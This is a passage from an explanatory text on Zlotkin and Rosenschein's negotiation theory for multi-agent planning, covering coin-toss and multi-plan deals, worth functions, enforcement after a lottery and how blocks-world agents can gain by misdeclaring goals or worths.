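- agent 2: 1/8 × 2 + 7/8 × 6 = 5.5

Subtracting these from 3 and 6 leaves each agent with a utility of ½. Agent 1 has a one in eight chance of incurring a cost of 6 for a goal that is worth only 3 to it.

The two agents are in the same position on the table and would pay the same amount alone, but agent 2 expects to pay more than twice as much as agent 1. The only difference between them is that agent 2 is willing to pay more. When the mechanism splits the surplus equally, agent 1's expected cost is

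(*w*₁ − *w*₂ + *r* + *R*) / 2

so each extra unit that an agent is willing to pay raises its expected cost by half a unit. This gives agents a reason to understate their worth.

The agents cannot always split the surplus equally. If the goal were worth 10 to agent 2 instead of 6, an equal split would require agent 1 to bear an average cost of only 0.5, but even the less costly role costs 2. The closest they can come is to give agent 1 that role for certain, so that agent 1 gains 1 and agent 2 gains 4. In task sharing, the all-or-nothing deal avoids this problem because one of its roles costs nothing and the total cost is no higher.

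Some agents may have no upper limit on the cost they would accept, or their designers may be unable to state one. For two such agents, Zlotkin and Rosenschein suggest a baseline that they call tidiness. A tidy agent offers to clean up after itself by doing enough of the joint plan to leave the other agent with no more work than it would have had alone. In the example with the grey blocks, each agent would offer to take the role that costs 6 and leave the other the role that costs 2. If we treat 6 as the worth of each goal, the agents toss a fair coin for the roles, and each has an expected cost of 4.

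Zlotkin and Rosenschein report that two tidy agents can reach an agreement whenever some joint plan satisfies both goals. The idea is easiest to apply when one agent can take over enough of the other's work. It is less clear what a tidy agent should offer when both must work throughout, as when carrying a heavy table.

### Four kinds of encounter

With worth as the baseline, an agent may accept a deal and still wish that the other agent did not exist. Zlotkin and Rosenschein use this to distinguish four kinds of encounter:

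- In a cooperative encounter, there is a deal that both agents prefer to achieving their goals alone.
- In a compromise encounter, both would rather be alone, but they prefer a deal to leaving the world as it is.
- In a mixed encounter, one agent welcomes the other's presence, and the other would rather be alone.
- In a conflict encounter, there is no deal that satisfies both goals and that both agents would accept.

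The slotted blocks world can produce all four kinds of encounter. In each row of the table below, the white block starts in slot 1 and the black block in slot 2. The compromise and mixed encounters also have two grey blocks in slot 3. The mixed encounter adds a stack of two blocks in slot 4, which combines two of the earlier examples. Costs are listed for agent 1, then agent 2.

| Encounter | Agent 1 wants | Agent 2 wants | Worths | Costs alone | Expected costs under the deal |
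|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | white alone in slot 2 | black alone in slot 1 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Compromise | white in slot 2, off the table | black in slot 1, off the table | 3, 6 | 2, 2 | 2.5, 5.5 |
| Mixed | white in slot 2, off the table, and the stack in slot 4 reversed | black in slot 1, off the table | 10, 6 | 10, 2 | 8, 4 |
| Conflict | white on black in slot 2 | black on white in slot 1 | any | 2, 2 | no deal |

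In the mixed encounter, agent 1 does 8 units of work instead of 10 because agent 2 helps it reverse the stack. Agent 2 does 4 units instead of 2, but it still accepts because its goal is worth 6 units to it.

Only the cooperative kind occurs in task sharing. An agent can always do its own tasks at its stand-alone cost, so it would refuse any deal that cost it more, no matter how much it values its goal.

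In state-oriented domains, the kind of encounter can depend on the worths as well as on the goals. If the agents in the compromise row valued their goals at only 2 each, they would be in conflict even though their goals are compatible. In the conflict row, higher worths would not help, because the white block cannot be on the black one while the black one is on the white one. Agents in that position need a different type of deal that does not promise to satisfy both of them.

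Zlotkin and Rosenschein also give a test for whether a situation is cooperative or compromise for a particular agent. We lower that agent's worth to its stand-alone cost, keep the other agent's worth the same, and check whether any deal is left. If so, the situation is cooperative for that agent.

This test can give the wrong answer when worths are high. Suppose that both goals in the compromise row are worth 7. Lowering one agent's worth to 2 leaves a total of 9, which covers the plan's cost of 8, so both agents pass the test. But under a product-maximising mechanism, each agent's expected cost is 4, compared with 2 alone. No deal could make both better off than they would be alone, because the plan costs 8 and their stand-alone costs add up to 4. The test fails because each agent passes it by leaving the more costly role to the other, which they cannot both do. Comparing each agent's expected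 cost under the chosen deal with its stand-alone cost, as in the table, gives the right answer here.

### What happens without an agreement

These results depend on what the agents expect to happen if the negotiation fails. In task sharing, each agent then does its own tasks. In a state-oriented domain, Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that the world then stays in its initial state, so no agent does any work or achieves a new goal.

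That assumption is harder to defend. If the couple cannot agree about the car, one of them may take it. In the compromise row, agent 1 gains ½ from the deal, but it could gain 1 by putting the white block on the black one before agent 2 acts. Agent 2 could then move the white block back to slot 1 and put the black block on top of it. This would undo agent 1's work at a cost of 4, less than agent 2's expected cost of 5.5 under the deal. The model assumes that such a contest does not happen, so designers who use it need a way to stop agents from acting before they agree.

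Weinberger and Rosenschein (2004), in *Passive threats among agents in state oriented domains*, studied a different alternative to cooperation, in which an agent threatens to stay passive and ignore opportunities to work together. If the agent does so, each agent has to achieve its goal on its own, one after the other. They found that this possibility divides the four kinds of encounter into further types.

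The cooperative row of the table shows why such a threat could matter. If agent 1 goes first, it does 4 units of work to move the black block to slot 3 and the white block to slot 2. Agent 2 then does only 2 units to move the black block from slot 3 to slot 1, the same as under the joint plan. An agent that can make the other go first therefore loses nothing by refusing to cooperate, while the other does twice as much work.

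## What can agents agree on when their goals conflict?

When one agent wants the white block on the black one and the other wants the reverse, no plan can satisfy both. If they fail to agree, neither gains anything. They can both expect to do better by agreeing to pick one of the two goals at random.

### Tossing a coin for the goal

The agents can toss a weighted coin, after which the winner carries out its own plan and the loser stands aside. Let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the worths of the two goals, *c*₁ and *c*₂ the stand-alone costs, and *p* the probability that agent 1 wins. The expected utilities are *p*(*w*₁ − *c*₁) and (1 − *p*)(*w*₂ − *c*₂), and their product is

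(*p* − *p*²)(*w*₁ − *c*₁)(*w*₂ − *c*₂)

Differentiating with respect to *p* gives

(1 − 2*p*)(*w*₁ − *c*₁)(*w*₂ − *c*₂)

If each goal is worth more than it costs, this is positive when *p* is below ½, zero at ½ and negative above it. A fair coin therefore gives the highest product, whatever the worths and costs.

Equal chances of achieving a goal do not guarantee equal benefits or the largest total utility. Suppose each plan costs 2, and the goals are worth 4 to agent 1 and 12 to agent 2. A fair coin gives the agents expected utilities of 1 and 5, or 6 in total. If agent 2 always achieved its goal, the total would be 10, but agent 1 would get nothing. With money, agent 2 could always achieve its goal and pay agent 1 half of the 10. Zlotkin and Rosenschein note that agents without money might offer promises of future work instead. But the agents would need to judge what each promise is worth,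 and without a limit on debt, an agent could keep settling old promises by making new ones. The theory excludes both payments and promises.

A coin toss can also help when the goals are compatible but achieving both costs more than they are worth. In the example with the grey blocks, each agent could achieve its goal alone at a cost of 2, but achieving both costs 8. If each goal is worth 3, their combined worth of 6 is less than the cost of the joint plan. Tossing a coin to decide which goal to achieve still gives each agent an expected gain of ½ × (3 − 2) = ½.

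The exception is when the initial state already satisfies agent 1's goal. Agent 1 will then refuse any toss and let the negotiation fail. Zlotkin and Rosenschein observe that the product formula still gives a fair coin in this case. This result is wrong because the formula sets agent 1's payoff without a deal to zero, when agent 1 would keep a goal worth *w*₁.

### Working together before the toss

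An immediate coin toss prevents the agents from sharing work that both need. Suppose one agent wants the block in slot 2 moved to slot 1, and the other wants it moved to slot 3. Both also want to reverse a stack of two blocks in slot 4. Working alone, each agent would need eight operations to reverse the stack and two to move the single block, a total of 10. If each agent's goal is worth 12, an immediate toss gives each an expected gain of ½ × (12 − 10) = 1.

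The agents can do better by reversing the stack together, at a cost of 2 each, and then tossing a coin to decide where the single block goes. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this a semi-cooperative deal, and write it as (*t*, *J*, *q*). The agents carry out a joint plan *J* that brings the world to an intermediate state *t*. They then toss a coin that agent 1 wins with probability *q*, and the winner continues alone to its own goal. If *q*ᵢ is agent *i*'s chance of winning, its utility is

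*q*ᵢ × (*w*ᵢ − cost of going from *t* to its goal) − expected cost of its role in *J*

The work in an agent's role in *J* is subtracted from its utility whether it wins or loses, so each agent's utility in the example is ½ × (12 − 2) − 2 = 3. The 1996 paper gives 4 because it subtracts the shared work only when the agent wins. Its other calculations for this kind of encounter follow the definition, and give 1 when the goals are worth 8 and 2 when they are worth 10.

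When each goal is worth 8, neither agent would pursue its own goal alone, since that would cost 10. Sharing the work on the stack makes it worthwhile for both to take part, even though only one will achieve its goal.

The best coin for a semi-cooperative deal is not always fair. Let *k*₁ and *k*₂ be what the agents spend before the toss, and let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be what they gain by winning it, after paying to finish the job. Agent 1's utility is *qv*₁ − *k*₁ and agent 2's is (1 − *q*)*v*₂ − *k*₂. Setting the derivative of their product to zero gives

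*q* = ½ + *k*₁/2*v*₁ − *k*₂/2*v*₂

Suppose the goals in the example are worth 8 to agent 1 and 12 to agent 2. Then *v*₁ = 6, *v*₂ = 10, and both agents spend 2 before the toss. Agent 1 should therefore win with probability 17/30, or about 57%. The agents' expected utilities are 1.4 and 2.33, compared with 1 and 3 under a fair coin. The agent with less to gain is more likely to win, so agents again have a reason to understate their worths.

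### Gambling when a plan could satisfy both agents

Agents may prefer a toss even when they could agree on a plan that achieves both goals. In the example with the grey blocks, the joint plan gave each agent a utility of ½ when the goals were worth 3 and 6. An immediate toss gives agent 1 the same ½ and agent 2 an expected utility of ½ × (6 − 2) = 2. A product-maximising mechanism that allowed both kinds of deal would choose the toss.

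In that encounter, both agents would rather have been alone. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give a more surprising example, in which the agents welcome each other's presence and still prefer to gamble. The example contains five copies of the grey-block problem, in slots 1 to 15, and two stacks that both agents want to reverse, in slots 16 and 17. An agent achieves its goal only if it gets everything it wants in all five copies and both stacks.

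Alone, each agent would do 5 × 2 + 2 × 8 = 26 units of work, and its goal is also worth 26. The agents have two main options:

- They can achieve both goals. Reversing the stacks costs each agent 4, and the five copies cost it an average of 4 each. Each agent expects to do 24 units of work, so its utility is 2.
- They can reverse the stacks together and then toss a fair coin. The winner places its own five blocks at a cost of 10, and the loser stops. The winner's utility is 26 − 4 − 10 = 12 and the loser's is −4, so each agent expects 4.

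The gamble is better because the second goal takes more work than it is worth. Achieving both goals takes 48 units of work in total, while reversing the stacks and achieving one agent's goal takes 18. The agents therefore give up a goal worth 26 to save 30 units of work.

The agents prefer the gamble only when their goals have low worth. If each goal is worth *w*, the full plan gives each agent *w* − 24, and the gamble gives it ½(*w* − 10) − 4, or *w*/2 − 9. The two are equal at *w* = 30, and above that both agents prefer the full plan. Between 24 and 30 they would accept either option but prefer the gamble, and between 18 and 24 they would accept only the gamble.

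Zlotkin and Rosenschein also prove that a semi-cooperative deal can beat every joint plan that achieves both goals only if the deal itself never achieves both. Suppose that whenever agent 1 wins the toss, it finishes in a state that also satisfies agent 2. Agent 2 would then rather lose the toss, since it would get its goal without doing the remaining work. Both agents would be content to let agent 1 win every time, which amounts to an ordinary joint plan that achieves both goals.

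### Working together after the toss

Sometimes the agents can do no useful work before they know who has won the toss. Suppose slots 2 and 3 each hold a stack of two blocks. Agent 1 wants to reverse the stack in slot 3 and leave the other as it is, and agent 2 wants the opposite. Each goal is worth 10 and costs 8 to achieve alone. Reversing either stack before the toss would help only one agent, so the best semi-cooperative deal is an immediate toss, with an expected utility of ½ × (10 − 8) = 1 for each agent.

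Two agents working together can reverse a stack with two operations each. They can agree to toss a coin and then both work on the winner's stack. The winner gets 10 − 2 = 8 and the loser gets −2, so each agent's expected payoff is 3 before the toss.

This is more than the 2 that each agent would get if it were alone in the world. The encounter is therefore cooperative, even though no state satisfies both goals and the two tasks have nothing in common. Each agent benefits from the other's ability to hold a block. The new deal gives an agent the same chance of achieving its goal as the immediate toss, but the agent always does 2 units of work instead of having an even chance of doing 8.

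Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this a multi-plan deal, (*δ*₁, *δ*₂, *q*). Each *δ*ᵢ is a joint plan that achieves agent *i*'s goal, with a possible lottery over the roles. The agents carry out *δ*₁ with probability *q* and *δ*₂ otherwise. If neither plan satisfies both goals, agent 1's utility is

*q*(*w*₁ − its cost in *δ*₁) − (1 − *q*)(its cost in *δ*₂)

Multi-plan deals may also remove the need to assume that both agents can play every role at the same cost. The agents can keep fixed roles and divide the gains by changing the odds of the coin toss instead of swapping roles.

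### One protocol for every encounter

The types of deal form a hierarchy in which each type includes the one before it:

pure deals ⊆ mixed deals ⊆ semi-cooperative deals ⊆ multi-plan deals

A pure deal is a mixed deal whose lottery has only one possible result. A mixed deal is a semi-cooperative deal whose intermediate state already satisfies both agents, so the coin toss makes no difference. A semi-cooperative deal is a multi-plan deal in which both plans begin with the same shared work and end with the winner of the toss working alone.

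The next table compares the best deals of each kind in the three main examples. The numbers are each agent's expected utility.

| Encounter | Plan for both goals | Immediate toss | Semi-cooperative deal | Multi-plan deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block with two rival destinations, and a shared stack (worth 12) | none | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Two stacks, with each agent wanting only one reversed (worth 10) | none | 1 | 1 | 3 |
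| Five problems with grey blocks, and two shared stacks (worth 26) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

In 1990, Zlotkin and Rosenschein proposed a Unified Negotiation Protocol for both cooperative and conflicting encounters, so designers no longer need separate rules for each. Their 1996 version defines it as any product-maximising mechanism in which agents negotiate over semi-cooperative deals, though multi-plan deals can be used instead. If each goal is worth at least the cost of achieving it alone, the negotiation set is never empty, because the agents can always toss a coin immediately to decide whose goal is achieved.

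Allowing semi-cooperative deals can make one agent worse off, although Zlotkin and Rosenschein say it will never lead to worse agreements. It cannot lower the highest available product of the agents' utilities. Suppose the goals in the last example in the table are worth 26 to agent 1 and 33 to agent 2. The plan for both goals leaves a surplus of 11, which the agents can split equally for 5.5 each and a product of 30.25. With the best coin, the gamble gives agent 1 about 4.6 and agent 2 about 6.6, for a product of about 30.5. The unified protocol therefore chooses the gamble, and agent 1 loses about a sixth of its utility. A designer who expects to build agents whose goals have low worth might reasonably vote against allowing semi-cooperative deals.

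### Agents with no limit on what they would pay

The tidy agents in the previous section would do any amount of work to achieve their goals, so a product-maximising mechanism has no finite worths to use. Instead, each agent offers to do enough of the joint plan to leave the other no worse off than it would be alone.

In a compromise encounter, this offer provides a substitute for worth. Let *T* be the total cost of the cheapest plan that achieves both goals. Agent 1 offers to bear a cost of up to *T* − *c*₂, which would leave agent 2 with its stand-alone cost, *c*₂. Agent 2 similarly offers up to *T* − *c*₁. If the agents treat these offers as worths and split the resulting surplus equally, agent 1's expected cost is

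*c*₁ + (*T* − *c*₁ − *c*₂)/2

Each agent's expected cost is thus its stand-alone cost plus half of the extra work that arises because both agents are present. With the grey blocks, this formula gives each agent the expected cost of 4 found earlier. If agent 2's stand-alone cost were 4 instead of 2 and the joint plan cost 10 instead of 8, the expected costs would be 4 for agent 1 and 6 for agent 2. The agents can reach this division with a lottery over roles, provided that neither share is lower than the cost of the cheaper role.

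Agents facing the grey blocks, with goals worth 3 and 6 to them, had expected costs of 2.5 and 5.5. Tidy agents' shares depend only on the stand-alone costs and the cost of the joint plan, not on what each agent's goal is worth to it.

Tidy agents do not need the gamble with the five problems, since they would always be willing to carry out the plan that achieves both goals. If the goals contradict each other, tidying up does not help, and the agents again have to toss a coin. A fair coin is still a natural choice, because it maximises the product for any finite worths.

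### Goals that can be partly achieved

So far, an agent has either achieved its goal or failed. In the example with five problems, an agent that gets four of its five blocks into place gains nothing. This rules out compromise even where it would be sensible. In *Compromise in negotiation* (1996), Zlotkin and Rosenschein replace the goal with a worth function, which assigns a value to every final state according to how well it satisfies the agent.

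The agent's utility from a joint plan that ends in state *f* is then

*W*ᵢ(*f*) − expected cost of its role

where *W*ᵢ is agent *i*'s worth function. An ordinary goal is the special case in which *W*ᵢ is *w*ᵢ for every state that satisfies the goal and zero for every other state. With a general worth function, the initial state *s* may already be worth something, so an agent should accept a deal only if it expects more than *W*ᵢ(*s*).

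Suppose instead that, in the example with five problems, each agent values each of its five blocks in place at 4 and each reversed stack at 3. Having everything is still worth 26, and the full plan still gives each agent a utility of 2. If the agents reverse the stacks together and toss a coin for all five problems, the winner gets 12, as before. The loser now gets 2 instead of −4, because it values the reversed stacks. Each agent's expected utility is therefore 7.

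They can get the same average with much less risk. Each agent takes two of the five problems for itself, and they toss a coin only for the fifth. The winner gets a utility of 8 and the loser gets 6.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein's standard example of a worth-oriented domain is a multi-agent version of the Tileworld, which Martha Pollack introduced as a test setting for AI planning. The grid contains tiles, holes and obstacles. A hole may have value for one agent or for both, and an agent's favourite state is one in which all the holes it values contain tiles. If there are too few tiles, the agents cannot both have their favourite state, but each can measure how much worse the alternatives are.

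In a small example, there are two tiles and four holes. Agent 1 values one hole at 6 and another at 4, and agent 2 values the remaining two at 6 and 4. Pushing a tile into any hole costs 2. Each agent's favourite state uses both tiles and is worth 10 to it. If the agents insisted on these states, they could toss a coin and then each push one tile into the winner's holes. Each agent's expected utility would be ½ × 10 − 2 = 3.

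Instead, both agents can relax their goals. Each pushes one tile into its more valuable hole, gives up the other hole, and gets 6 − 2 = 4 for certain.

Relaxing the goals is sometimes worse than tossing a coin. Suppose each agent values having tiles in both of its holes at 10, but a tile in only one of them at 3. The compromise gives each agent 3 − 2 = 1, while the toss still gives it 3. When the work is the same either way, two agents in symmetric positions should compromise if they value the compromise more than half as much as complete success, and toss a coin if they value it less.

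*Compromise in negotiation* uses multi-plan deals for these domains because either a single compromise state or a deal with two different plans can be best. The agents negotiate together how satisfied each will be and which joint plan will achieve that. If a single compromise state is best, both plans in the deal can be the same.

Two agents can reach any Pareto-optimal result with a lottery over at most two plans. We can plot every plan as a point, with agent 1's utility on one axis and agent 2's on the other. Lotteries over any number of plans fill in the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. Every Pareto-optimal result lies on the shape's outer edge, which is made of straight lines between pairs of the original points. A lottery over the two plans at the ends of a line can produce any result on that line. Lotteries also make the set of possible utilities convex, as Nash assumed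 in his proof.

Worth functions require more from designers than goals do, because a designer has to rate every state the agents might reach, in units comparable with the cost of the work and with the other agent's ratings. This is easy for tiles and holes but hard for many real disputes. *Resolving Goal Conflicts via Negotiation* describes a different approach, which Katia Sycara built into a program called PERSUADER. It resolves labour disputes in which the goals are vague, nobody can list all the subgoals, and the parties do not know their utilities precisely. The program proposes relaxed versions of the parties' goals, then modifies its proposals. This suits the way people describe what they want, but without precise utilities nobody can calculate which settlement has the highest product of utilities, so the theory's guarantees do not apply.

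### What holds the loser to the deal

Every deal that uses a coin toss gives both agents a reason to agree to it, but the loser no longer has a reason to comply once the coin has landed. In task sharing, the loser of an all-or-nothing lottery at least gets its own tasks done while it does the other agent's. When goals conflict, the loser may have to work solely for the winner, or stand by while the winner makes the loser's goal impossible.

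Zlotkin and Rosenschein acknowledge that following the contract may no longer be rational after the toss, but they assume that agents will follow it anyway. They leave agreements without binding commitments for future research. They also cite a result from game theory that if all the players see the outcome of a lottery, a contract based on it is self-enforcing only if it specifies a Nash equilibrium of the original game for every outcome.

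The multi-plan deal over two stacks fails this test. After losing the toss, an agent can save 2 units of work by refusing to help. The winner then has to reverse its stack alone, which takes 8 units of work. If both agents anticipate this, each has an expected utility of only 1, the same as from an immediate toss, so the deal's whole advantage depends on enforcement. An immediate toss is safer if the winner can finish first, because the loser would then need 16 operations to restore the winner's stack and reverse its own, which is more than its goal is worth.

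Semi-cooperative deals don't always avoid this problem. The loser has finished its work when the coin lands, but it must still stand aside, which can be harder than working. In the example with the shared stack, suppose the winner has moved the single block to slot 1. The loser can move it to slot 3 with two operations and achieve a goal worth 12, so it gains 10 units by breaking the deal. The winner then has the same reason to move the block back.

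With two stacks, the loser gains less by breaking the deal. If it only refuses to help, it gains 2 by avoiding its share of the work. If it can reverse its own stack before the winner acts, it gets 10 − 8 = 2 instead of −2, a gain of 4. A penalty of more than 4 would deter both, whereas the shared-stack deal needs a penalty of more than 10.

The size of the necessary penalty thus depends on how easily the loser can pursue its own goal after the toss and how much work the deal still requires from it. As with penalties for lying, someone outside the negotiation has to impose it. That outsider has to monitor agents that are supposed to do nothing as closely as those that are supposed to work.

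## Why does honest reporting fail once actions have side effects?

A postman who hides a letter still has to deliver it himself. He can still gain by hiding it, as in the example of the star with four roads, but the extra trip limits the gain and often cancels it. When actions have side effects, a lying agent may avoid this extra work, because another agent pursuing its own goal can bring about the state the liar secretly wants. An agent can therefore ask for less than it needs, do less of the work, and still get everything it needs.

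In *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1991) found lies that benefit the agents who tell them in the blocks world, and their 1996 paper works through several such lies. As in task sharing, the agents make declarations before they bargain, but here they announce their goals. Each agent's declared stand-alone cost also serves as the worth of its goal.

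### Asking for less than you want

Suppose a table has only three slots. Slot 1 holds a black block, slot 2 holds a white block, and slot 3 holds a stack of two grey blocks. Agent 1 wants the black block in slot 2, on top of a grey block that stands on the table. Agent 2 wants the white block in slot 1, also on top of a grey block that stands on the table.

Working alone, each agent needs eight operations. For example, Agent 1 would put the white block on the black one, move a grey block to slot 2, move the white block to slot 3, and then put the black block on the grey one in slot 2.

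Together, they can achieve both goals with the same eight operations. As in the earlier example with grey blocks, one agent holds the black block while the other moves the rest, so one role costs 2 and the other 6. Honest agents toss a fair coin for the roles, so each has an expected cost of 4 and a utility of 8 − 4 = 4.

Suppose agent 1 claims that it wants the black block on any other block in slot 2. It could apparently achieve this alone in two operations by putting the black block on the white one. But agent 2 needs the white block in slot 1, so the block under the black one has to be grey. The only arrangement that satisfies both declared goals therefore also satisfies both real goals.

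The joint plan is therefore the same, but agent 1 now appears unwilling to do more than two operations. The only deal left gives agent 1 the role with two operations and agent 2 the role with six. Agent 1's apparent utility is zero, but its true utility is 8 − 2 = 6. Agent 2's utility falls from 4 to 2.

This lie wastes no work, since the two agents' true utilities still add up to 8. The final state also satisfies both what agent 1 declared and what it wanted, so the outcome gives no evidence of the lie that could trigger a penalty. A phantom letter is riskier because it can be discovered when the other postman asks for it.

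Zlotkin and Rosenschein state that the lie helps under every type of deal, but they give figures only for mixed deals. The same calculation for the other types supports them:

| Type of deal | Agent 1's expected utility if honest | Agent 1's expected utility if it lies |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | 4 | 6 |
| Mixed | 4 | 6 |
| Semi-cooperative | 4 | 6 |
| Multi-plan | 4 | 4.5 |

With pure deals, honest agents face a tie between two ways to assign the roles, and the lie rules out the one agent 1 dislikes. With semi-cooperative deals, no coin toss over the goals appears to benefit both agents, so they settle on the same plan.

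Multi-plan deals reduce agent 1's gain from lying because they allow agent 2 to achieve agent 1's declared goal alone. In the deal with the highest product of apparent utilities, agent 2 just puts the black block on the white one with probability ¼. With probability ¾, the agents carry out the full plan, with agent 1 in the role that takes less work. The first outcome is worth nothing to agent 1, so its true utility is ¾ × 6 = 4.5.

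An agent can also invent an entirely different goal. In another of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, agent 1 claims that it wants slot 3 empty and nothing on top of the black block. Alone, it could do this in four operations by moving both grey blocks onto the white one. Splitting the apparent saving equally again gives agent 1 the role that takes two operations, and its true utility is again 6 if the agents finish in the same state as before.

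However, this lie is riskier than their account suggests. The same eight operations could leave the black block on top of the white one in slot 1 and the second grey block alone in slot 2. That satisfies both declared goals but not agent 1's real goal, so agent 1 also has to influence which plan the agents choose.

Both lies make the goal look easier to reach from the initial state. The declared goal must also share at least one state with the real goal, or the liar could never achieve its real goal. This overlap doesn't guarantee success, because the agents may choose a state that satisfies only the declared goal.

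### What the liar has to know

The looser goal works because agent 2 needs the white block somewhere else. Suppose agent 2 instead wants the black block on the white one in slot 2. An honest agent 1 would then be in conflict with agent 2, and under mixed deals neither would do anything. If agent 1 declares the looser goal, the declared goals are compatible, and the agents toss a coin to decide who moves the black block. Agent 1 then expects to do one unit of work for a result it does not want.

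Lying therefore gains agent 1 two units against the original opponent and loses it one unit against this one. If these are the only possible opponents, agent 1 should lie whenever it thinks the chance of meeting the original one is more than one in three. Agent 1 needs only a reasonable guess about which opponent it faces, although a reply in the online discussion of *In the Pareto world liars prosper*, an essay on bargaining, states that a liar needs to know both the other player's utility function and the available options.

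### Lies between agents in conflict

Even when agents have contradictory goals and at most one of them can succeed, an agent can improve its odds in the coin toss by lying.

In the earlier example, two agents both want the stack in slot 4 reversed but want the block in slot 2 moved to different places. If each agent's goal is worth 10, which is also the cost of achieving it alone, honest agents reverse the stack together at a cost of 2 each, toss a fair coin to decide where the block goes, and expect a utility of 2 each.

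Suppose agent 1 claims not to care where the reversed stack stands. Building it in slot 3 would take four operations instead of eight, so agent 1's stand-alone cost appears to be 6. The agents still reverse the stack in slot 4 because agent 2 needs it there, so agent 1 gets what it wanted while making a shared goal look like mainly agent 2's demand.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein calculate that this raises agent 1's chance of winning the toss to 4/7 and its utility to 2 4/7. They value the declared goal at 8, although it appears to cost only 6. If we value it at 6, the formula for semi-cooperative deals gives agent 1 a 5/8 chance of winning and a true utility of 5/8 × 8 − 2 = 3, and agent 2 is left with a utility of 1.

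Agents can tell this kind of lie even when they don't share a goal. In the earlier example with two stacks, each agent wants only its own stack reversed, and each goal is worth its stand-alone cost of 8. Under the multi-plan deal, in which both agents work on the winner's stack, honest agents each have an expected utility of ½ × (8 − 2) − ½ × 2 = 2.

Now suppose a white block is on top of agent 2's stack. Agent 1 claims it would be equally happy with its own stack reversed or with the white block alone in the slot where that stack now stands. Agent 1 could achieve this invented alternative by itself in six operations, by moving its two blocks out of the way and the white block in, so its goal appears to be worth 6 instead of 8.

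The agents will never choose the invented alternative. It requires them to move three blocks, which takes six operations however many agents take part, whereas two agents can reverse a stack in four. So if agent 1 wins the toss, both agents work on its real goal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this an "interference decoy". It lowers the apparent worth of agent 1's goal, and the mechanism gives agent 1 better odds to make up for this.

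They put the new odds at 4/7. Agent 1's apparent utility is then

4/7 × (6 − 2) − 3/7 × 2 = 1 3/7

and agent 2's utility is the same. Agent 1's true utility is 4/7 × (8 − 2) − 3/7 × 2 = 2 4/7, compared with 2 if it had been honest.

Giving agent 1 a 4/7 probability of winning makes the two apparent utilities equal, but it does not maximise their product. If that probability is *q*, the product is (6*q* − 2)(6 − 8*q*), which is highest at *q* = 13/24. There, agent 1's true utility is 2⅓ and agent 2's is 1⅔. Agent 1 still gains by lying, but by a third of a unit instead of four sevenths.

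### Can a mechanism prevent lies about goals?

Zlotkin and Rosenschein report that they were "unable to construct" an incentive-compatible mechanism for state-oriented domains in which goals are private, but they do not prove that none exists.

The example with three slots rules out every mechanism that always picks a pure or mixed deal from the negotiation set. Agent 2 can use the same trick as agent 1, by claiming that it wants the white block on any other block in slot 1. Under these mechanisms, either agent can therefore secure a utility of 6 by lying to an honest opponent. For honesty to be a Nash equilibrium, each agent would have to get at least 6 when both are honest, or 12 in total. The best deal gives them only 8 in total, so none of these mechanisms can make honesty an equilibrium.

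This argument does not cover mechanisms that sometimes choose a wasteful outcome. For example, a mechanism that never moved the blocks would be useless, but it would give nobody a reason to lie.

Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991) observed that many procedures for reaching Pareto-optimal group decisions are open to manipulation. Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, argued with diagrams that, given a few further assumptions, every bargaining system with Pareto-optimal outcomes has situations in which liars can exploit it.

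*Of Mechanism Design and Multiagent Planning*, by van der Krogt, de Weerdt and Zhang, gives the strongest result. It uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory to show that, without payments, the only mechanisms that make honesty a dominant strategy for planning agents with general utility functions are dictatorial, meaning they always pick a plan that one particular agent likes best.

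Zlotkin and Rosenschein require only that honesty be a Nash equilibrium, but when the declarations alone determine the deal, this is equivalent to requiring that it be a dominant strategy. Honesty must be the best reply to an honest opponent in every encounter, so it must be the best reply to every goal an opponent could declare.

The more important difference is that the theorem covers agents with "general utility functions", which can rank plans in any order, whereas an agent in a state-oriented domain always prefers to achieve its goal with less work. A restriction of this kind can sometimes make honest mechanisms possible, so the theorem does not settle whether they exist for state-oriented domains.

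A partial remedy is for the agents to know how much each other's goals are worth. If both agents knew that each goal in the three-slot example was worth 8, agent 1 could not appear unwilling to do more than two operations. The agents would still split the eight operations equally on average, and agent 1 would gain nothing by declaring the looser goal. The 1996 paper did not examine the case where worths are known but goals are private. Bergman, Pavlov and Rosenschein (2004) studied this case in *Negotiation in state-oriented domains with incomplete information over goals* and found that an agent can still benefit in some encounters by declaring a goal that takes less work to achieve, though there are limits on which lies are beneficial.

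Making the other agent harder to predict may also help. *Lying in negotiations a maximally bad problem* suggests that an agent that has to use one false utility function with many partners will struggle to find one that exploits them all. Van der Krogt and colleagues show that suitable payments remove the incentive to lie about goals, including in a blocks world where goals are the only private information.

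### Public goals and private worths

Sometimes an agent's goal is obvious, but how much the goal is worth to the agent is not. When two cars approach an intersection, their lanes show where each driver wants to go but not how long each is willing to wait. Zlotkin and Rosenschein study this case for agents that have compatible goals, know each other's stand-alone costs, and negotiate over mixed deals.

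As in the grey blocks example, each agent has a reason to understate its worth. If both understate too much, their declared worths no longer cover the cost of the joint plan, and the agents miss an agreement that would have helped both. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare this to the free-rider problem, in which everyone hopes someone else will pay for a shared benefit.

They propose two mechanisms, which begin in the same way. Both agents declare a worth simultaneously, and the next step depends on how these compare with their stand-alone costs:

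- If both agents declare at least their stand-alone cost, they bargain as if the declarations were true.
- If only one does, that agent decides what happens. It can make the other a take-it-or-leave-it offer, or simply achieve its own goal alone.
- If neither does, the strict mechanism ends the negotiation and nobody does anything. The tolerant mechanism lets them bargain as if the declarations were true.

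Zlotkin and Rosenschein also recommend a strategy for choosing what to declare. Let *w*ᵢ be agent *i*'s true worth, *c*ᵢ its stand-alone cost, *T* the total cost of the cheapest joint plan, and *r* the cost of the cheapest role in such a plan.

When at least one agent welcomes the other's presence, both use the min-sufficient strategy and declare

min(*w*ᵢ, max(*c*ᵢ, *r*))

This is the lowest worth that normally permits an agreement. Declaring less than *c*ᵢ would give up the right to bargain, and declaring less than *r* would put the declared worth below the cost of every role. The agent never declares more than its true worth.

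When both agents would rather be alone, their stand-alone costs add up to less than *T*, so declaring those would not be enough. They use the min-concession strategy instead and declare

min(*w*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ + (*T* − *c*₁ − *c*₂)/2)

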